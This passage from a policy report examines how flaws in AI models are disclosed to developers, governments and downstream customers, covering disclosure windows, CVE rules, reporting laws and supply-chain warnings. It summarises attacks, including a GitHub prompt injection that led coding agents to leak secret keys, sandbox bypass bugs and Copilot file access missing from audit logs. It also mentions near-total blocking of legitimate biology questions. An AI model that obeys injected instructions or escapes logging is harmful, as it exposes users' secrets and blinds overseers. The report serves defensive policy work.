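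The policy has five exceptions. Transluce can withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making weapons, and can redact personal information. It can also keep some attack prompts secret to test a repair, which is useful because a developer that has blocked only the prompts it received will fail on the others.

Under another exception, Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but it also puts users of an uncooperative company's product at risk, because a developer that threatens researchers might still fix a dangerous flaw quickly if told about it.

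The last exception is for binding agreements. Companies sometimes require evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get special access, and its terms can override the 60-day limit. In that case, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during evaluations. The standard seems to leave the length of the window to each evaluator. Other early adopters include METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

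An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposes terms that would narrow the gap left by non-disclosure agreements. Its more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want evaluators who work inside AI companies to be free to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. Companies could remove material only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter doesn't specify the time limit, and a company could remove a lot on "security" grounds if it decides what the word means.

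AEF-1 may also do too little to keep evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company, but not whether they are about to. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman adds that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. These criticisms concern the evaluations, but the same pressures could affect when results are published, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request for more time.

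### How other windows compare

Anthropic has chosen much shorter windows for vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' software. From January 1, 2027, it will give vendors 30 days to deal with flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for both. If a vendor hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. It will wait 30 days after a patch is available before sharing full technical details. Its seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same.

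The company says the 90-day window was based on the assumptions, no longer true, that people would repair bugs at human speed and were unlikely to find the same bug independently. It will still negotiate a longer period when a repair is unusually slow, as can happen in critical infrastructure. Anthropic had also missed some of its own deadlines. It acknowledged that it still had not published certain serious vulnerabilities more than 90 days after reporting them, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

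A 30-day window suits a bug that AI can help to fix, but it would not make an unsolved weakness in a language model easier to repair. Even so, the window contrasts clearly with Anthropic's own main bug bounty, whose May 2026 terms set no deadline for letting finders publish.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly asks people who find security flaws in its systems to keep the flaws confidential until both sides agree on disclosure. If they still disagreed after 60 days, Transluce could not both keep to its usual limit and follow that rule. An evaluator should settle such a conflict before testing begins, when it can still decline the work.

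### Between full publication and silence

Finders can publish part of an attack. Official advice to evaluators in Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil a test, while documenting the method, the system tested and the uncertainty in the results. Withholding details makes the work harder to check.

Delaying the code's release does the least harm if other researchers can still get the model later. Open-weight models often remain available, but the developer of a hosted model may have changed or retired it by then. The Whisper Leak team, for example, collected all its results before the providers deployed their fixes, so nobody can now repeat those measurements on the repaired services. A delay also leaves defenders without a ready-made way to test their systems. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* argues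 that attackers will find the time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are usually too busy.

A paper can explain a general technique even if its prompts are redacted. ADVERSA redacted its prompts, so readers know that academic framing worked but can't tell how much depended on the exact wording. Researchers can ask the author for the prompts, but that leaves one person to decide who is trustworthy. REPRO released the program that generates its attacks but withheld the full collection of attacks. Others can check that the method works, although a new search may find different prompts and success rates. Withholding the collection gives fairly weak protection, because anyone who can run the program can produce new attacks.

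Withholding details may also give researchers a false sense of having done enough. *Recognition Without Mitigation* reports that researchers who withheld their code or prompts took no other concrete precautions and were less likely than others to offer defenders even general advice.

Aggregate results reveal even less. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The consortium published an overall grade for each model, but gave results for each type of harm only as averages across all eight. It withheld the prompts and the code, and didn't name the specific attacks it used.

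Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They also wanted to stop developers from training models on the test, which would raise the models' scores without making them much safer. But without the prompts and answers, outsiders can't easily investigate a surprising result, that three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Those models may have been robust, misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automatic judge may also have made mistakes.

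Withholding separate results for each model hampers child protection as well as research. Child-safety experts told the team that these results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish them later, once it can report margins of error. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing only averages.

Vetted researchers can check much more. MLCommons reserves its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed the attacks. A review from outside the consortium would be more convincing. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) shares full transcripts with affected providers and, in confidence, with the conferences or journals reviewing it. Peer reviewers can check the evidence before publication, but most later readers have to trust them. Any system of vetted access needs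 fair admission rules, or it will favour well-known institutions and leave out the independent finders who discover many jailbreaks.

Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions to preserve researchers' credit while the details stay private. A team could deposit its full results with a trusted third party on the day it notifies the developer, and later prove it was first. This would remove one of the main reasons to rush out a preprint, if other researchers accepted the deposit as proof of priority. When someone announces a jailbreak but withholds the method, as Pliny did, a deposit would also make the claim much easier to check later.

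## What do governments and emergency response teams do?

Public bodies do four jobs when someone finds a flaw in an AI model. A coordinator passes the report to the companies affected and helps them agree on a publication date. A record keeper names the flaw and publishes an entry for it. A tester attacks models and tells developers which attacks worked. A regulator can compel a company to report a flaw or restrict a model.

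One organisation often does several of these jobs, and the jobs can conflict. Companies tell a coordinator more if they don't expect punishment, but a regulator has to be willing to punish them. Testers often get access by promising confidentiality, which conflicts with a record keeper's job of publishing. In the United States, CISA pays for the CVE list, coordinates disclosures and issues binding security orders to other federal agencies. The UK's NCSC gives defensive advice but belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign computers.

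### How CERT/CC handles an AI report

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes the center's mission as helping experts communicate and serving as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the center's parent body, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), saw an urgent need for a team that could do similar work for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* calls the resulting AI Security Incident Response Team the first of its kind.

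Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles a report. The report arrives through CERT/CC's online platform, VINCE, either directly or from the FLARE-AI form, and staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review it. If they think the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the developers, the vendors and the companies that have built the model into their own products. They can also issue a CVE identifier and publish a vulnerability note for users. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a patch exists, compared with Project Zero's 90 days.

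CERT/CC is most useful when a flaw affects several companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says finders often notice a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors' models have it too. But CERT/CC cannot make a company respond, as its 2025 note on two widespread jailbreaks showed.

CERT/CC has closer ties to the government than a finder might assume. The Defense Department sponsors its parent organization, the SEI, which helped build the intake platform for a new federal clearinghouse. A foreign developer could reasonably ask who else will see its report, although DeepSeek sent CERT/CC a statement in 2025.

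### Which model flaws get a CVE identifier?

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* to consider what would happen if flaws in machine learning systems received identifiers. The CVE Program still has no simple answer to whether flaws in models qualify for them. It applies its general definition of a vulnerability, and its 2024 rules prohibit refusing an identifier solely because the technology is AI.

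In practice, whether a vulnerability receives an identifier depends largely on the company. The programme authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each one describes which vulnerabilities it covers. OpenAI (2025) is the authority for its own products. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements) and "policy bypasses", and generally excludes problems on its own servers, where its hosted models run. Microsoft, by contrast, gave EchoLeak an identifier even though it fixed the vulnerability entirely on its own side.

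A prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, is a clearer example of an accepted flaw. It has a record in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. The record lists it under a class of weakness created for software that fails to neutralise text before passing it to a language model. The flaw suits the CVE system because GitLab distributes numbered versions, so the record can list exactly which ones users need to replace.

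One flaw that never got an identifier is the bypass of Cylance's malware detector described earlier. OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is the clearest refusal, but it is one company's policy and doesn't bind the rest of the programme.

The chip maker NVIDIA argues that CVE identifiers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not to models. It sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some are bugs in the software around a model. Others are supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, which need different tracking. The rest are statistical behaviours, such as memorisation, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA wants application designers to handle.

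This works for GitLab, whose engineers could change the application. It works less well for the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, which exposed private data through a specific technique that OpenAI could at least partly block. A shared name would have helped Azure customers ask whether the same filter protected them. It would help even more with open-weight models, because thousands of organisations may be running the same flawed file. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in where the line is drawn.

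The CVE Program has lately focused on a different problem, the large number of ordinary bugs that AI tools discover. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a July 30, 2026, forum on the subject. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and overworked open-source maintainers. According to the CVE Program (2026), they supported further work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader changes. The program is also running a pilot in which leading AI researchers become numbering authorities and are told not to assign identifiers to issues with no real-world security relevance.

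AI companies will therefore have more influence over the public record of vulnerabilities, and some may also decide whether flaws in their own products belong in it. Its funding is another weak point. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* describes CISA as the sole sponsor of the CVE programme, and the contract that keeps the programme running nearly lapsed in April 2025.

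### The US clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks that they are real, and helps prioritise and distribute patches.

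The clearinghouse takes software bugs, including those that AI finds, but has no stated role in handling flaws in models. The order never mentions jailbreaks, prompt injection or data extraction. A bug in a program that loads model weights would presumably qualify, but a prompt that gets Fable 5 to write an exploit would not. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, which may be why the clearinghouse deals with what AI can do to other software.

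The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. Government and industry engineers validate the reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first. The administration was still building a way to notify affected organisations without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials said the project depended on a 2015 information-sharing law due to expire that September.

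SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not specified who would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter about disclosure policy, criticised the order in its June 2026 issue for containing nothing about how vulnerabilities would reach defenders. This is slightly unfair, since the order mentions distributing patches, but it sets no deadline for reporting vulnerabilities to the people who have to write those patches.

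Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could help organisations decide what to repair first. A list of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for attackers. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that by December, financial regulators were defending their own security in Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. Gold Eagle is based at the Treasury, but there is no public evidence that the breach involved it.

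In October, Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. It did not include CISA, which has the most experience coordinating disclosures with infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts were concerned the group could struggle without the agency.

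### Does the September accord cover disclosure?

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on each model, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

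None of these layers requires a company to tell the government, the public or other developers about a flaw. The people who run and check the controls report to the board committee, which makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify. Someone outside the company who finds a flaw has no role in the process. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which could later include disclosure. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump described it as morally binding.

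### Testers and their secrets

CAISI and AISI usually test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both examined several versions of the company's classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Private testing before release gives a developer time to fix weaknesses that would otherwise reach customers.

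Government testers also find new attacks themselves. AISI developed one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Closed models had been harder to attack because outsiders could not see their parameters. A government that develops such an attack has to decide whom to tell and how much to publish, like any other finder, but it may also have uses for the attack.

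The June order moved some American testing towards the intelligence agencies. It calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order doesn't name CAISI and gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

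Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. It may be right to keep a working attack secret, but if the general results are withheld too, businesses choosing a model lose an independent source of information. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework for this early access. Publishing it would at least show what the government does with flaws it finds before a model is released.

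When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models with new security-related abilities and to quickly share any jailbreaks or patterns of abuse it discovers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A team will also monitor incoming jailbreak reports around the clock. These commitments are useful, but they cover only one company and set no deadline for sharing what it finds.

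### Who has to report what?

In the UK, neither AISI nor the NCSC runs a compulsory reporting scheme for model flaws, and their joint 2025 guidance encourages developers to accept reports voluntarily. The EU and China have legal duties, but those duties begin at very different points.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | Nobody has to | Safeguard bypasses, voluntarily | Usually the developer | No legal deadline | Guidance issued in 2025 |
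| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Normally within 15 days, and 2 or 10 for the gravest cases | Postponed with the other high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 |
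| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | A national response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | September 11, 2026 |
| China's vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | Vulnerabilities in their products | The industry ministry | 2 days | September 1, 2021 |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public AI services | Illegal content | The relevant authorities | No fixed number of days | August 15, 2023 |

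Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that has led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak before anyone has misused it, the developer therefore has no serious incident to report.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to its most powerful models.

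The 2026 postponement applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not to developers of the largest general-purpose models. The new dates for the high-risk duties are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure, but manufacturers must report only when they learn that attackers are using a flaw or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, a deadline that is hard to apply to flaws that are never fixed. An AI assistant that customers install would normally count as a product. A chatbot available only through a website may fall outside the law, although the law covers remote services that a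 product needs in order to work.

China's rules are much broader because they require companies to report a vulnerability even if nobody has exploited it. In late 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j. One of the company's engineers had reported the vulnerability to the Apache project, which maintains Log4j.

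The rules also forbid people from giving unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. They concern hardware and software, so it is unclear whether they cover model flaws such as jailbreaks. If they do, a Chinese finder with a transferable jailbreak could warn OpenAI but not CERT/CC, which would defeat the purpose of having a neutral coordinator. Separate rules on generative AI do cover a model's behaviour, and they require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

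### What if the government uses the flaw?

A government that hears about a flaw early can warn people, but it can also use the flaw for spying. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its charter in 2017. An agency that learns of a new vulnerability that is not public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board weighs the danger to American users against the flaw's value to intelligence and law enforcement, and also considers the effects on business and foreign relations. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders each year.

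The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't account for how long it used them first. The agency exploited one Windows flaw for more than five years, former officials told the Washington Post, and told Microsoft only after losing control of its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Someone published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

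The danger depends on the flaw. An intelligence agency probably gains little from a secret jailbreak of an American model, because it can ask the company for a version with fewer safeguards. A prompt injection like EchoLeak would be much more tempting because it could make a foreign official's AI assistant leak private email. Officials designed the equities process for ordinary hardware and software, so it is unclear whether they would send either kind of flaw through it.

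The clearinghouse makes this concern more pressing because the order gives the NSA a part in setting it up. The order neither bans using submitted vulnerabilities for attacks nor mentions the equities process. Such a ban would not hinder defenders and would give foreign companies a reason to take part.

In 2023, dozens of security specialists raised a similar objection to the Cyber Resilience Act in an open letter. They warned that requiring reports of unpatched flaws within 24 hours would create a database that governments could misuse and criminals could steal. The final law lets a national response team delay passing on a report for good security reasons. The concern is better documented in China. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the industry ministry shares the vulnerability reports it receives with bodies connected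 to the country's main civilian intelligence service.

Governments can also overreact, as the American government probably did with its order against Fable 5. Overreaction affects reporting as well as the model's users, because a company that expects a 90-minute ultimatum has a reason to delay confirming a jailbreak or to describe it as minor. Anthropic has promised to share jailbreaks with the same government that issued the ultimatum.

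### The case for compulsory reporting

Voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps. Piao and colleagues found that coverage in AI vendors' disclosure policies depended heavily on the type of flaw. About 90% covered model extraction and 71% covered prompt injection, but only 27% covered jailbreaks. McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal structure for reporting them. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose flaws.

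Compulsory reporting would let one body compare what different companies find. If three developers each notice the same technique in their logs, none may know that it works on other companies' models, but a body that receives all three reports can warn the rest. Regular reports would also show whether jailbreaks are becoming rarer or companies are merely admitting fewer. Mark Warner's proposed Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 would improve the American government's tracking of AI security and safety incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, though a jailbreak that has caused no harm would rarely qualify.

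The main practical objection is that a duty to report every successful prompt would overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. The duty might also discourage companies from looking for flaws, because they would only have to report the ones they know about. A sensible law would therefore cover confirmed universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on several companies' models, and flaws that criminals are already using. Within a few days, the developer would report the type of harm, the models affected and how far the repair had progressed. It would share working prompts only when someone needed them to test a defence.

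Who receives a report matters as much as the deadline. American pilots can report their own safety mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before it passes the lessons on, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. AI developers could likewise report to a coordinator that has no power to withdraw a model and no interest in espionage. The coordinator would alert a regulator when a flaw crossed a published threshold. CERT/CC has the experience for this job, but it would need clearer independence from the Defense Department and the clearinghouse. It would also need the legal power to demand answers, which it has never had.

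## How do the businesses and people who use a model learn of a flaw?

A report to a coordinator doesn't help a school that uses a vulnerable AI maths tutor until somebody fixes the tutor or warns the school. There may be several companies between the school and the model's developer. The tutor might come from a small software firm that rents the model through a cloud host, such as Amazon's AWS. If the model has open weights, the firm may have downloaded a copy that a stranger finetuned and posted on a hub such as Hugging Face. The developer probably doesn't know that the school uses its model, and the pupils may not know which model the tutor runs on.

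| Who | What they can do about a flaw | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Filter inputs, withdraw a version, write to the customers who use it | Which versions are vulnerable |
| Model hub | Put a warning on the model's page or remove the file | Which other files descend from the flawed one |
| Finetuner | Rebuild from a corrected version and warn downloaders | That the original model has a flaw |
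| Application maker | Filter inputs, cut an agent's permissions, change version, switch model, warn customers | What the attack needs in order to work |
| End user | Stop using a feature, keep private data out of it, check past results | Which product had the flaw, and when |

The application maker has the most options, and few of them require knowing the attack itself. For instance, a firm can cut an agent's permissions knowing only which ones the attack uses.

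Finetuned copies of a model are the easiest to miss. Each has its own name and file, so a warning about the original model won't mention them unless someone recorded where they came from.

### Repairs that nobody announces

Cloud companies can repair a flaw without telling anyone, and they used to disclose flaws only when customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). In June 2024, Microsoft promised to issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

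This promise doesn't cover flaws that Microsoft rates below "critical". In July 2025 Korman, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording this in the audit log, which companies use to check who has opened which documents. The log entry went missing if a user asked Copilot not to link to the file, and sometimes by accident. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* recounts that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it in August, and said it would neither issue a CVE identifier nor inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had publicly described the logging errors a year earlier.

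Microsoft explained that customers didn't need to update anything. But a company investigating a theft of documents, or a hospital that has to account for access to patient records, would need to know that its old logs might be incomplete. An announcement would have helped attackers very little, since the trick no longer worked.

Silent repairs can also fail later without customers noticing. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log. Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, but logging for two of the four later became unreliable again and had not been fixed by March 2026. Datadog was one of the few organisations that knew to check, though it sells monitoring tools and so benefits from such findings.

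### Which version is the customer using?

Developers usually offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", points to whichever version the developer currently recommends, while a snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", always means the same version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) advises programmers to use snapshots, because a model behind an alias can change without notice and break their application. But a customer on an old snapshot doesn't get improvements that the developer trains into newer ones.

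*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers and seven hosts publish about changes to models. All nine developers had versioned names, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently referred to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases in 19 months. Eight developers published release notes, but only two of them explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety tests.

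One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. The study also covers only public information, so it would miss a developer that emails its customers about security changes.

A warning that names only the model could be wrong for some of its users, because a cloud host may retire the model on a different date than its developer does or add its own filter. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but AWS listed it until September 10. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The host Replicate avoids part of the problem by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using the version they tested. Finetuning would change that code, however, so customers can't use it to connect a finetuned copy to its source.

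Even customers who hear about a better version may hesitate to switch. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a change of model as a full software release, with new tests, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently. A business is unlikely to do that work soon if nobody has told it that the old version is vulnerable.

### Advisories, inventories and VEX

Ordinary software has a partly automatic system for warning users about vulnerabilities. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. When a vulnerability in one of them becomes public, the vendor can publish an advisory in CSAF, a machine-readable format. Microsoft began publishing CSAF advisories for all its CVEs in November 2024. A supplier can add a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to report whether a particular product is affected.

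VEX exists because an inventory alone produces too many alarms. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product. At that rate, if a scanner finds 200 vulnerabilities, only about ten need attention, and VEX is meant to show which.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to models, datasets, prompts and the tools an agent can use. According to *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), it records what an AI system consists of and how it was run. If finetuners listed the model they started from, a warning about that model could reach users of the finetuned versions.

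These tools work only if someone has named the flaw. Radanliev and colleagues note that VEX "cannot describe vulnerabilities that do not already have an identifier". Few model flaws get one. Inventories can also be incomplete. The same paper cites a review of 50 open-source SBOMs, two fifths of which lacked component versions.

Radanliev's team built a system that combines an AIBOM with records of what an agent does. This changed the verdict for 31% of the AI-specific components on whether a vulnerability could be exploited, for instance because a network rule already blocked the tool an attacker would need. But the team judged the results against its own rules, not against real attacks. When some activity records were missing, those rules also tended to produce a verdict of "not affected", which is dangerous because users might not be warned of a real flaw.

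Model cards are more common than AIBOMs and can describe known weaknesses, but people mostly read them when choosing a model, so a later correction helps only those who happen to look again.

### One flaw, followed down the chain

Programmers use GitHub to store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there use AI agents that automatically read proposals and comments from strangers. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that an outsider could hide instructions in this text and make an agent reveal the project's secret keys, which give access to its code and paid services. The attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

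Reporting the flaw to the companies went reasonably well. Guan reported it to Anthropic in October 2025, and in November the company rated it 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue but later paid $500. Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's account, copied in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

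None of the three developers then issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory. Maintainers with a complete inventory would have known that their project used Anthropic's agent, but their scanner would have had no entry to match, and nobody could have written a VEX statement. Anthropic added security advice to the agent's documentation, but only people who reread the documentation would have seen it.

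Most projects had their first chance to learn of the flaw in April 2026, when Guan published it, about six months after Anthropic learned of it. Guan told The Register, in an interview copied by ThreatCluster, that "some of the users are pinned to a vulnerable version". If an attacker had used a stolen key to alter a project's software, the people using that software would have depended on the project to notice.

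Anthropic said it had not designed the agent to withstand prompt injection, and GitHub called the problem an "architectural limitation". These may be fair descriptions of a weakness that has no complete fix, but they are also good reasons to warn customers, who might otherwise assume the agent is safe to use on text written by strangers.

Anthropic issued a normal warning about a bug in its coding tool, Claude Code, that let the tool write files outside its permitted folder. The company said that users with automatic updates had already received the fix and told everyone else to update. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reproduces the advisory.

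But an identifier doesn't guarantee that the right people will see it. Claude Code has a sandbox, a barrier that limits which internet addresses it can contact. For five weeks in late 2025, a bug made the "block everything" setting allow everything. The bug got a CVE identifier, but it was listed under a library inside Claude Code that most users had never heard of, as Guan complained in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. A component inventory would have helped, since it could have listed the library.

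Guan later reported a second flaw in the sandbox. Anthropic replied that it had already found and fixed this flaw, but the company had not issued an identifier or mentioned the fix in its release notes. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, did warn users in *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, citing SecurityWeek's article.

Disclosure to customers shows signs of improvement. In August 2026 the security company Novee presented similar attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic issued a CVE identifier after several patches, Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 and changed how its agent decides what to trust, and OpenAI documented the risky file as untrusted. Customers of all three could find at least some public information, but only Anthropic is reported to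 have issued an identifier that a scanner could use.

### When the remedy causes the disruption

The Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 shows that customers need warning of the remedy as well as the flaw. The government's order took effect at once, so businesses that relied on the model had no time to prepare a replacement. The model returned on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services. Customers who rented it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer, and Anthropic gave them no date, saying only "as quickly as possible".

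The new classifier then sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8, so a business that had tested its product on Fable 5 could find that a different model was answering some of its customers. Something similar had happened in biology since the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and expected this to frustrate legitimate users.

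When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without notifying users, though it disclosed the practice in the model's long safety document. After researchers complained, Anthropic said it would make the switch visible, according to Fortune (2026). Without a notice, a customer who gets worse answers can't tell whether the cause is a bug, a repair or a deliberate restriction.

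A business can limit the damage by testing a replacement model in advance. It should also check that the replacement resists the same attack, since many attacks work on more than one model.

### What do developers have to tell their customers?

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to businesses that build on those models (European Commission, *Article 53*). The required contents include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date and how it works with other software, but the list doesn't mention vulnerabilities (Springlex, *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, 2024).

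According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation is supposed to help businesses understand a model's "capabilities and limitations", so a developer might still have to describe a serious weakness in it. But a duty to keep a document current is much weaker than a duty to alert customers within a set number of days. Open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most powerful, so the finetuners and small firms that build on them may get no documentation.

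Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to update their documentation after relevant changes, including changes to the model, and to keep old versions for ten years, according to the law firm Kennedys. These records could later help a business work out what it had been using. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes that the rules become enforceable for older models only in 2027.

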